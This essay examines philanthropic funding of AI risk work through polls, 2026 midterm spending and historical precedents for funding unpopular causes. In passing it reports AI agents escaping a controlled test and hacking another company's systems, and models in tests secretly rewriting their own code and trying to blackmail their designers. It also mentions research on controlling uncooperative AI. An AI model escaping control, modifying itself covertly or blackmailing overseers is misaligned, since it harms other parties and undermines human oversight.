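- On machines that could do nearly all paid work better than people, 31% were in favour of development and 27% against.
- 34% expected such machines to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. 26% expected them to be beneficial.

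Respondents also rated AI below most of the other global risks on a list of fifteen. The public therefore accepted the need for caution but gave it low priority, and had no settled view on advanced AI itself. A funder in 2018 could truthfully have described the public as either supportive or unsupportive, because most people had probably never considered these questions before YouGov asked them.

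### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later the Future of Life Institute, now well funded by Buterin's gift, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most eminent scientists, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had supported, then published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

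Most Americans already shared some of this worry. When Monmouth repeated its question in January 2023, before the letter, the share who were worried had risen to 55%. In May a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation.

But few people consider AI the most likely cause of human extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group with funding from Open Philanthropy, asked roughly 2,400 American adults to choose the most likely cause from a list. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. This is strong evidence that the public ranked AI low, particularly since the group's funder might have preferred a different result.

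Funders responded to the attention by spending more on policy. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. An informal tally on the Effective Altruism Forum had put the total nearer $100 million in 2023, so Coefficient Giving probably uses a wider definition. Under either estimate, much of the money still follows Coefficient Giving's own recommendations, and it cites this concentration as a reason for other donors to join.

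The next large source of money is likely to be people who work at AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The pledges do not commit anyone to funding work on AI risk, but many early employees came from the circles that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had funded. Their money also depends on the success of an AI company, a conflict of interest that few earlier donors to unpopular causes had.

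### Anthropic and Public First

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the company barred the group from using the money to "influence federal elections". The group could still spend it on things like public education and polling.

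Public First Action also gives money to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors. By the spring it had given three of them at least $5.5 million. Anthropic's gift could not be used for this, so Transformer infers that the money came from other donors, whom the group declined to name. The restriction probably mattered less than it seems, because having $20 million for its other work lets the group spend more of its remaining income on elections.

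Six people, including the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, had given to the super PACs directly and under their own names. The largest of these donors, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. Transformer found it ironic that a campaign for transparency at AI companies was hiding its donors. The criticism is fair, and more serious for election spending than for research grants, because voters can use a donor's identity to judge an advertisement.

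The main opponent was Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Leading the Future disclosed its donors, but it also funded Build American AI, which does not have to disclose where its money comes from.

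### The November 2026 midterms

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the Public First network spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and the Leading the Future network spent at least $54 million. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' totals probably also include state races and spending that did not name a candidate. Public First's figure is about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risk by 2023.

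The most expensive fight was a June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was a defeat for Public First's donors but hardly a vote for less regulation. The fight also cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman dropped because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

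Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them won in November, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 of its 48 candidates winning and two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported. But many of its candidates held safe seats, and a donor can raise this rate by choosing people who were going to win anyway.

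Leading the Future's larger campaign investments turned out badly. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The network also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

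It is still hard to tell from the election which side's money worked. Democrats won control of Congress in a strong year for the party, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Both networks also campaigned mostly in primaries and, as Miller and colleagues note, largely kept out of competitive general elections. Musk, a larger donor than either network, spent more than $445 million on the election, mostly for reasons other than AI.

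Voters' views on data centres were much clearer. Stan counts 41 ballot measures on them, and voters took the restrictive side in 40. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties.

### What Americans thought in late 2026

The table draws on Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and, for the AP-NORC poll, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The three Ipsos polls appear in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

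| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, adults, September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters, October | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, adults, October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
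| Quinnipiac, adults, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, September | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Navigator, October | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

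The table paraphrases the questions from the pollsters' reports. The first three rows differ mostly because people are much readier to say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen than to call extinction a high risk. The 73% figure therefore overstates how many people share the funders' main fear, but the figure of a third is probably too low, since someone can take a 10% chance of extinction very seriously without calling it high.

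People also worry more about other harms. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. These answers are reasonable, given that hacking had already happened. But they mean that a funder who cites the 86% support for safety standards cannot assume that the public shares the funder's reasons for wanting them.

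Few people now oppose the general aim of keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to do this, with similar shares in both parties. Navigator found that even among people who love the technology, 57% favour more regulation. The parties differ more on how worried to be. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

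### Where AI ranks

Navigator, a progressive polling project, regularly asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. This was the largest rise of any issue that year, and it put AI level with crime and taxes. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care.

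AI trails other issues by more when survey respondents can choose only one answer. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy. When Gallup asked adults after the election about the country's most important problem, 20% said inflation or the cost of living and another 16% said the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

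Two findings seem to point the other way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Voters who object to noise and electricity bills are also not necessarily worried about losing control of AI. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports on Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which polled 1,221 adults in April 2026. Harm from AI to politics came third, at 51.9%, and harm to the economy seventh. The survey had never asked specifically about AI before, so it cannot show that the fear had grown. People can also fear harm from AI without wanting Congress to deal with it first.

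The remaining disagreement between AI risk funders and the American public is therefore mainly about priority. The public agrees that AI is dangerous and wants the government to act, but it ranks several other problems higher. Funders need less justification for this kind of disagreement than for any other.

A second gap concerns particular policies, and the public could still turn out to oppose some of what funders pay for. When Quinnipiac offered four choices on the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A funder campaigning for a halt would therefore have the support of a large minority, but not a majority. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), which reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether.

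People's answers are less stable when polls ask about competition with China. Most people told CBS that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. Many people evidently want both, and a campaign that emphasised the drawbacks of slowing down might reduce support for it. Polls are also a poor guide to opinion on technical questions, such as whether to control computer chips or let federal law override state law, because few people have heard the arguments.

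### Did funders, events or distrust move opinion?

The share of American voters who said AI could get out of control was roughly the same after the incidents of 2026 as before them. During the summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned in public over the danger of extinction. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025. That was also close to the 61% of May 2023, though the 2023 question was worded differently. Most people who would say this in a poll had evidently reached that view soon after ChatGPT appeared, if not before.

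Hostility to the industry also came before the summer. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll, published in May, in which seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data centre and 48% strongly opposed one. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Events seem to have made people care more about a belief they already held. The number who put AI among their top five issues nearly doubled between August and October, soon after the hacking became public. The share calling AI's effect on society negative also rose, from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could easily be chance. The timing does not prove that the hacking was the cause, because an election campaign was also under way, candidates were attacking data centres, and the heads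 of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed news of those calls.

Fear for jobs grew over a longer period. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. AI risk funders have generally not focused mainly on employment, so they probably deserve little credit for this part of the change.

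Distrust of AI companies is widespread but not new. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. Distrust explains why people want outside regulation better than it explains why they became more concerned in late 2026. In Navigator's October poll, 48% chose independent experts among the groups they most trusted to regulate AI, and only 21% chose AI companies.

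The case that funders moved mass opinion directly is weak. A Monmouth poll found that a majority was already worried before the open letter of 2023, and Public First's advertising in a few dozen races could not have changed national opinion much. Funders' indirect influence may be larger. They paid for the research groups and conferences where many of today's best-known critics, and some heads of AI companies, first took the danger seriously. When those people spoke publicly, journalists already had a vocabulary for the subject and experts to consult. Polls cannot measure this influence, and decades of films about murderous machines had given the public much the same idea without philanthropists' help.

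## What a list of vindicated causes can prove

Nobody yet knows whether people who fund work on AI risk will prove right, so their defenders point to earlier donors who did. The defenders usually take their examples from lists that other people compiled, and most of those people set out to find successes.

### How compilers choose their cases

The consultancy Bridgespan studied fifteen "breakthrough initiatives", including polio vaccination, CPR training, car seats, tobacco control and same-sex marriage. Ditkoff and Grindle, in *Audacious Philanthropy*, report that nearly 90% of them took more than twenty years, 80% needed a change in government funding or policy, and about two-thirds had at least one gift of $10 million or more. They don't explain how they chose the fifteen or compare them with campaigns that failed. If two-thirds of failed campaigns also had a gift that large, such a gift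 would not predict success. Ditkoff and Grindle mention that donors have given large sums to work on climate change and American schools without transforming either, but they don't check whether those efforts lacked the features they recommend.

Ditkoff, Grindle and colleagues (2017), in *15 Success Stories of Audacious Philanthropy for Large-Scale Social Impact*, concede that their data set is "not large enough to establish a causal connection". The more serious problem is that it contains only successes, which adding more successes wouldn't fix. For example, they advise donors to persist for decades, but they leave out donors who persisted and still failed, such as the Carnegie Institution, which funded the Eugenics Record Office for more than twenty years. A donor whose campaign has achieved nothing in twenty years therefore can't tell from these cases whether to continue.

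The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Almanac of American Philanthropy* is much larger. Its introduction, *How Philanthropy Fuels American Success*, promises "an authoritative collection of the major achievements" of American giving. The Carnegie Corporation, which made a grant for the book in 2013, described it as a compilation of philanthropy's "greatest achievements", so its sponsors expected it to cover achievements from the start.

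The Roundtable used a better rule for political causes. Some of the Almanac's policy entries also appear in the guidebook *Agenda Setting* (Miller, Zinsmeister and May, 2022). According to its preface, projects were included because they were consequential, not because they were desirable. They include Charles Koch's free-market programmes for students and the $26.5 million that Atlantic Philanthropies spent on the campaign for Obamacare. This is the fairest rule in any of these collections, because it didn't require deciding who was right. But a project generally had to be consequential to be included, so the guidebook omits most of the money donors spent to no effect. Its entry on the Garland Fund, for example, covers the fund's support for the American Civil Liberties Union but leaves out the NAACP grant and the socialist newspaper that folded within months.

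The guidebook is less neutral about abolition, which it credits to committed philanthropists "with truth on their side". A donor can tell in advance whether she is committed, but believing that she has truth on her side doesn't show that she does. Mary Harriman presumably believed it when she paid for eugenics in 1910.

Joel Fleishman, a law professor and former foundation executive, produced a casebook of "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) describes reading all 100 cases while looking for causes to fund. He complained that the casebook included no failures or dissenting views, though he blamed foundations for publishing so little about their results. Of the 14 cases he found most impressive, nine dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came later.

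Karnofsky suggested that doing good had become more crowded. American governments spent 0.26% of national income on health in 1902 and 7.06% in 2009, so a foundation that pilots a rural hospital now adds much less. The historian David Hammack and the sociologist Helmut Anheier also write in *Foundations in the United States* (2016) that foundations lost leverage after the Second World War as government spending grew. They call much of the accepted story of foundations' achievements "a myth". Donors today may therefore be able to do less than even the real early successes suggest.

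Open Philanthropy, which grew partly out of Karnofsky's work, tried to fill the gap. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) describes a history project meant to produce more information about what philanthropy had achieved. Soskis's reviews of marriage equality and tobacco control were sceptical about how much donors had contributed, but both reviews covered campaigns that had won. Open Philanthropy did study some failures. Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report on how new fields grow included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates never persuaded most scientists. The organisation was less careful in naming its meeting rooms. One is named after deworming, even though Open Philanthropy accepts that the long-run effects of deworming could be close to zero, and another is named after cage-free egg campaigns that it mostly funded itself.

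Studying only successful campaigns also can't establish why they succeeded. Ditkoff and Grindle attribute the success of same-sex marriage partly to a clear goal and a well-tested message. Leslie Crutchfield, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The 'Warping Effects' of Philanthropy* (2020), credits donors who shared power with state and local groups. Both explanations could be right, but showing that would require looking at campaigns that did the same things and lost.

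### The cases side by side

The table covers failures and disputed causes as well as successes. Years are counted from the entry point. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that private money changed the result or its date, whether or not the result was good.

| Cause | Entry point | Opinion then | Funders' share of the money | Years to majority support | Years to law | Verdict | Evidence that money mattered |
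|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Britain's slave trade | 1787 | Ignored | Unknown; mostly small gifts | Unknown; mass petitions after 1 | 20 | Right (moral) | Moderate |
| Ending American slavery | 1833 | Opposed | Unknown | No majority before the Civil War | 32 | Right (moral) | Weak |
| Prohibition | 1894 | Unclear | Rockefellers: almost 25% in New York in 1920, probably far less nationally | Unclear | 25 | Repealed 1933 | Weak |
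| Women's suffrage | 1909 | Opposed by most male voters | 38 donors gave nearly 75% in New York in 1917 | 8 (New York) | 11 | Right (moral) | Fairly strong |
| Eugenics | 1910 | Ignored | Most of one office's costs | At most 27 | 17 (*Buck v. Bell*) | Condemned | Strong in Virginia, weak in California |
| School desegregation | 1930 | Opposed by most white people | Small | At most 24 | 24 | Right (moral and legal) | Moderate |
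| Population control in India | 1952 | Unclear | India spent over ten times as much as Ford in 1961–66 | Unclear | 24 (compulsion allowed) | Coercion condemned | Moderate for targets, weak for force |
| Contraceptive pill | 1953 | Already favoured birth control | Most research outside Searle | 0 | 7 | Right (moral and factual) | Strong |
| Law and economics | 1974 | Ignored | Unknown | Never tested | No single law | Disputed | Moderate |
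| Legal marijuana | 1996 | Opposed, except for medical use | Unknown | 17 | 16 (first states) | Popular but disputed | Moderate |
| Tobacco control | 1991 | Ranked low | Unknown | 0 for some limits, 14 for restaurant bans | Already under way | Right (factual) | Moderate |
| Same-sex marriage | 2001 | Opposed | Foundations: roughly two-thirds, on incomplete figures | 10 | 14 | Right (legal; moral less settled) | Moderate |
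| Oregon's Measure 110 | 2020 | Unclear; 58.5% voted for it | Over 80% from one group | 0, then reversed | Under 1 | Reversed 2024 | Fairly strong |

When donors took up these thirteen causes, the public, or most of those who could vote, clearly opposed only five: American abolition, suffrage, desegregation, marijuana reform and same-sex marriage. The public ignored three others, gave tobacco control low priority and already supported birth control. Opinion on the remaining three is unclear. Donors therefore defied a majority less often than the tradition's admirers suggest.

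Four of the five opposed causes in the table have since proved right, while none of the condemned or repealed ones clearly faced a hostile majority at the start. This doesn't show that public opposition is a good sign, because the table leaves out the bad causes that opposition defeated. All the mistaken causes it includes became law or government policy before anyone counted them as mistakes. When the public stops a bad idea, nobody has to repeal it or apologise for it, and historians seldom ask who funded it.

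For the same reason, we can't infer from seven vindicated causes out of thirteen that donors are right about half the time. These are famous cases, and donors also backed a great many causes that are now forgotten.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 unpopular causes are right, and that funders back right causes three times as often as wrong ones.

1. 50 of them are right and 950 are wrong.
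2. Say funders back 30% of the right ones, which is 15, and 10% of the wrong ones, which is 95.
3. They have then backed 110 causes, of which 15 are right.
4. 15 ÷ 110 = 0.136, so a funded unpopular cause has about a 14% chance of being right.

Only the ratio between 30% and 10% matters. With 3% and 1% the answer would be the same. In general, if *p* is the share of unpopular causes that are right, and funders back right ones *k* times as often as wrong ones, the chance is *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*). It varies a great deal:

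| How often funders back right causes, compared with wrong ones | 1% of unpopular causes are right | 5% are right | 20% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |
| Equally often | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 times as often | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| 10 times as often | 9% | 34% | 71% |

The top row describes funders whose wealth or friends mislead them. Even funders with good judgement mostly back wrong causes if right ones are rare. If 5% of causes are right, funders must be more than 19 times as likely to back a given right cause as a given wrong one for most of the causes they fund to be right. A 14% chance of being right can still justify a grant if the possible gain is large enough, but that is a different argument from claiming a good record.

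A historian writing about these 1,000 causes a century later would probably write about the 15 right ones that funders backed. That list would be the same whether funders had also backed 15 wrong causes, making half their choices right, or 735, making 2% right. Because it leaves out the wrong causes that funders backed, the 35 right ones they passed over and the hundreds of wrong ones they turned down, nobody can work out either *p* or *k* from it.

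Estimating them would require complete records of what donors funded and refused, judged by someone who didn't choose the donors for their successes. The Garland Fund comes closest among these cases, because historians have studied its grants in detail. They found a small grant to the NAACP that helped lead to *Brown*, support for a civil-liberties group that survived, and many payments to organisations that soon closed. But historians probably wouldn't have studied the fund so closely without the NAACP grant.

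### Verdicts from the winning side

An American listing vindicated causes in 1920 could have included Prohibition. In 1937 the list could have included compulsory sterilisation, which most Americans by then supported, probably in part because eugenicists had campaigned for it. Past campaigns may also be part of the reason people admire the causes they do now, since children learn about abolition and civil rights in a country that those movements changed.

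People also disagree about successes a century old. Between 1912 and 1932 Julius Rosenwald, who helped build the retailer Sears, Roebuck, funded about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, called him a personal hero. The historian Maribel Morey replied that Rosenwald was effective but "absolutely not" heroic, because his schools left white supremacy unchallenged.

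The best reply is that some verdicts rest on evidence the winners didn't produce. Enslaved people were escaping long before abolitionists had any power. Smokers died earlier than non-smokers while the tobacco companies were still winning the argument. The victims of eugenics could have explained in 1937 what was wrong with it. This reply works well for abolition, suffrage and tobacco control. It is much weaker for the law and economics movement, because people who disagree about what makes a ruling good have no independent evidence to settle the disagreement.

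### Money that follows opinion

Donors can look far-sighted because they joined a cause that was already gaining support. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began funding tobacco control long after most Americans had accepted that smoking caused cancer. Support for same-sex marriage had risen eight points before the Haas, Jr. Fund made its first large grant.

Paul Engler, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, thinks this is the usual pattern. He argues that mass protest changes what the public will accept, and that large donors then pay for the lobbyists and lawyers who turn the change into law. His main example is Birmingham in 1963, after which President Kennedy backed a civil-rights bill that many experts had thought impossible. Engler works for an institute that encourages donors to fund protest, so he has an interest in this account too. He is right that donors often arrive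 late, but his account fits the 1960s better than it fits marriage equality, where coming out to friends and relatives probably mattered more than marches.

If donors mostly pick causes with rising support, they will collect a long list of winners without judging whether a cause is right. The factor of three in the calculation would then measure their skill at spotting trends, which on its own would have led a donor to back eugenics in 1925.

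Defenders can answer that a cause with rising support can still lose. Support for same-sex marriage was slightly lower in 2009 than in 2004. Suffrage depended on one vote in Tennessee, and *Obergefell* was decided by five votes to four, so a late donor could still have made the difference. The Tappans and the Garland Fund can't have been following public opinion. For most of the other donors, though, this answer shows only that late money can be useful, not that they had more foresight than the public.

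### Credit for those who paid

Much of this history comes from people with a reason to praise philanthropy. The Carnegie Corporation helped pay for the Almanac. Atlantic Philanthropies republished Ditkoff and Grindle's article, which credits Atlantic with funding much of a successful motorcycle-helmet campaign in Vietnam. Washington Monthly's *Successes of Philanthropy* is a sponsored series of stories "as told by the foundations and philanthropists themselves". According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Put Up $150,000 to Highlight Philanthropy's Successes*, the series' backers gave between $10,000 and $32,000 each. The organisers said that nobody had to pay to have a story included, and most of those who contributed early stories had not.

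Foundations and their admirers are also quicker to claim influence over successes than over failures. Karnofsky noted that Fleishman's casebook implicitly credited the Rockefeller Foundation's population research with slowing the world's population growth, though he thought other explanations were stronger. Oscar Harkavy of the Ford Foundation said that outside consultants had no part in India's sterilisation campaign of 1976. If one foundation's research could lower birth rates across the world, it is hard to see how another foundation's advisers, working inside India's health ministry, could have had no influence on what the ministry did.

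Exaggerating a funder's credit doesn't make the cause less right. Abolition would have been right even if the Tappans had achieved nothing. Some funders have also paid for unflattering research. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's own evaluators, for example, said they could not work out its share of the credit. But the argument from precedent is meant to justify giving money, so it must also show that the money made a difference. If a cause would have won at the same time anyway, its donors wasted their money, even though they were right about the cause.

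The clearest evidence that private money changed events comes from the pill, women's suffrage, Virginia's sterilisation law and Oregon's Measure 110. Most people now approve of the first two, while Virginia has apologised for its law and Oregon has reversed most of Measure 110. Evidently, money can decide the outcome whether or not the cause is good.

### What survives

A list of causes chosen because they were later vindicated cannot show how often unpopular causes are right, but a single case from it can refute a universal claim. American abolition refutes the claim that an unpopular cause must be wrong. It also refutes the claim that donors should never fund a cause the majority opposes, since under that rule the Tappans should have withheld their money in 1833 and waited for a majority that still had not formed in 1860. A critic can accept this and still object to particular methods,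 such as buying rifles for John Brown.

The cases don't show that unpopular causes are more likely to be right than popular ones, because none of these lists compares how often each kind is right. If 5% of unpopular causes and 30% of popular ones were right, public opposition would be a good reason to doubt a cause, and abolition would still appear on every list.

A funder who learns that most people reject a cause should usually become less confident in it. How much less depends on who objects and what they know. New York's cotton merchants were poor judges of slavery because they profited from it. Free Black Americans were good judges of colonization, the plan to resettle them in Africa, because they knew whether they wanted to leave and what they would be giving up.

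## What the cases license for AI risk funders, and what they do not

History doesn't show that donors usually pick the right unpopular causes, so AI risk funders need a defence that would hold even if most donors were wrong. Rob Reich offers one in *Just Giving* (2018).

### The discovery argument

The judge Richard Posner once called the perpetual charitable foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". Voters can't remove its trustees, and customers can't desert it for a rival. Reich quotes the complaint in an earlier essay for Boston Review, where he argues that this freedom can be useful to a democracy:

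1. Citizens may agree on an aim, such as better schools, without knowing how to achieve it, so somebody has to try things.
2. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need them sooner, so neither has much reason to pay for a risky experiment that takes decades.
3. A foundation has an endowment and answers to nobody, so it can afford to wait.
4. Even the largest foundation is small beside a rich government. It succeeds when a government or an industry takes over what worked, as happened with Carnegie's public libraries. Experiments that fail come to an end, and other people learn from them.

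In the book, according to CSIP Ashoka's *Just Giving*, Reich gives foundations a second role, which is to promote justice between generations.

Tobacco control fits the discovery argument well. Nearly everyone wanted fewer people to die of lung cancer, and the open question was which laws would help. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid economists to find out, and each state could then decide whether to raise its cigarette tax. But the foundation also paid for coalitions that pressed states to act. The discovery argument doesn't cover those coalitions, because they were campaigning for an answer they already had.

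Same-sex marriage fits Reich's argument less closely, because his essay is about finding better means to "democratically agreed upon aims" and Americans disagreed about the aim itself. Still, from 2004 voters in other states could observe same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, and they kept rejecting it until enough of them changed their minds. In 2015 *Obergefell* took the decision away from the remaining states, and from then on the justification has to be that marriage is a right no majority may withhold.

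Eugenics also fits the discovery argument as Reich states it. Mary Harriman paid for risky research, and some thirty states adopted sterilisation laws. But most of the evidence came from the office that wanted the laws, the people sterilised couldn't refuse, and repeal couldn't undo the operation. The argument therefore needs conditions that Reich's essay leaves implicit. Independent people must be able to check the results, those who bear the risk must be able to refuse, and ending the experiment must end most of the harm.

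Much AI risk research meets these conditions. Coefficient Giving reports that its grantee Redwood Research pioneered work on controlling uncooperative AI systems, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute now does such work too. The institute can stop if it decides the work is useless.

AI risk funders may have less time than earlier donors did. Reich's case for foundations depends on their patience, and the donors of 2005 were patient. Coefficient Giving now says philanthropy has only a "narrow window" to have this much effect, and that many experts expect AI to become smarter than people within a decade. If those experts are right, the public will have little time to look at the results and decide.

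### Saunders-Hastings's objection

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings accepts that philanthropy often does good. In Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), a podcast interview about her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she describes two harms that donors can do at the same time. They can take control of matters that citizens should decide together, and treat the people they help as poor judges of their own interests. For example, the Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if their plans matched its priorities. This involved no corruption and may have helped the schools, but officials were setting policy partly to suit a donor.

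Emma Saunders-Hastings holds that it is "presumptively objectionable" for the very rich to control matters of common concern, as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Doing Good and Doing Well*. In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), she had already argued that rich people's influence can be undemocratic even if they mean well and never approach an official. She accepts in her book that donors can test new ideas but denies that this justifies giving them broad latitude, according to Sarah Reckhow's review, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*.

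Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a response to Reich, adds that a democracy can want long-shot experiments without wanting rich people to choose them. The government could cut the tax breaks for foundations and offer the money, in grants of $10 million or $50 million, to anyone with a good proposal. A jury or a lottery could pick the winners. A jury in 2005 would probably not have picked Yudkowsky's institute, though a lottery might have. AI risk funders could try this with part of their own money.

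Saunders-Hastings's objection is strongest when donors take a decision away from voters, and voters weren't deciding how to develop AI. Until about 2023, a few companies chose how fast to build and what to test, and few legislators had looked at the question. Donors who paid for independent tests, or helped bring the subject before legislators, gave the public more control than it had before. In a review of Theodore Lechterman's book *The Tyranny of Generosity*, Saunders-Hastings acknowledges that the democratic case against philanthropy assumes that public institutions respond to citizens better than donors do.

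*Policy Plutocrats* (2016), a study of almost 200 leading American philanthropists, found that more than half had serious policy ambitions, but also that such donors support groups that speak for unorganised people. The people an AI catastrophe would kill are almost entirely unorganised, while AI companies are few and rich.

This reply doesn't cover everything AI risk funders do. If a donor and a company privately agree on what counts as safe, the public has no more say than if the company had decided alone.

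### A forecast of harm

Tobacco and population control are closer precedents for AI risk funders than abolition, because these funders rely on a forecast. Epidemiologists were right about smoking, but population experts were wrong about famine.

The funders' defenders can point out that the evidence has grown. Coefficient Giving says that once-theoretical arguments now have some empirical support. In artificial tests, AI models have secretly rewritten their own code and tried to blackmail their designers. It also cites a survey in which biologists and skilled forecasters estimated that, if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times higher by 2028. Some models matched the virologists on those tests within months.

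Critics can reply that the survey's condition has come true but its prediction has not. The fivefold increase is still an opinion, whereas epidemiologists could count the deaths from smoking. Campos and Schiff report that some researchers who work on AI's existing harms consider fears of catastrophe overblown or even pseudoscientific.

"Pseudoscientific" is too harsh a word for AI risk research, which now includes experiments that other people can repeat. People have seen AI systems deceive users and break into computers, but the claim that AI could kill or disempower everyone still depends mostly on argument.

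As with population control, some measures would be worthwhile even if the forecast were wrong. Better security at AI companies and independent tests of new systems are examples, because criminals and spies are already a threat. A long halt to AI development would not be worthwhile in that case, because sick people would wait longer for any treatments that AI could have helped discover.

### Who is asking for this?

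Black parents in South Carolina signed the petition that led to one of the cases in *Brown*. Gay couples in Hawaii applied for marriage licences before any large donor would help them. People who had escaped slavery toured the country demanding its end. They all had a claim of their own and could object when donors got it wrong, as Black activists did over colonization.

AI risk has no group quite like this. Defenders can answer that everyone alive is at risk, and that most Americans tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet safety standards. People not yet born are also at risk but can't ask for protection. Reich's argument about justice between generations gives foundations a reason to act for them.

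But eugenicists also said they were acting for future generations, and the unborn can't contradict anyone who speaks for them. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* that donors owe people a say partly because donors claim to be helping them, which a company pursuing profit does not. They imagine rich parents who set up a trust for their adult children that unlocks only at certain ages and perhaps only for approved purposes. The children accept freely and end up better off, but the parents have still insulted them by implying that they can't manage their own lives.

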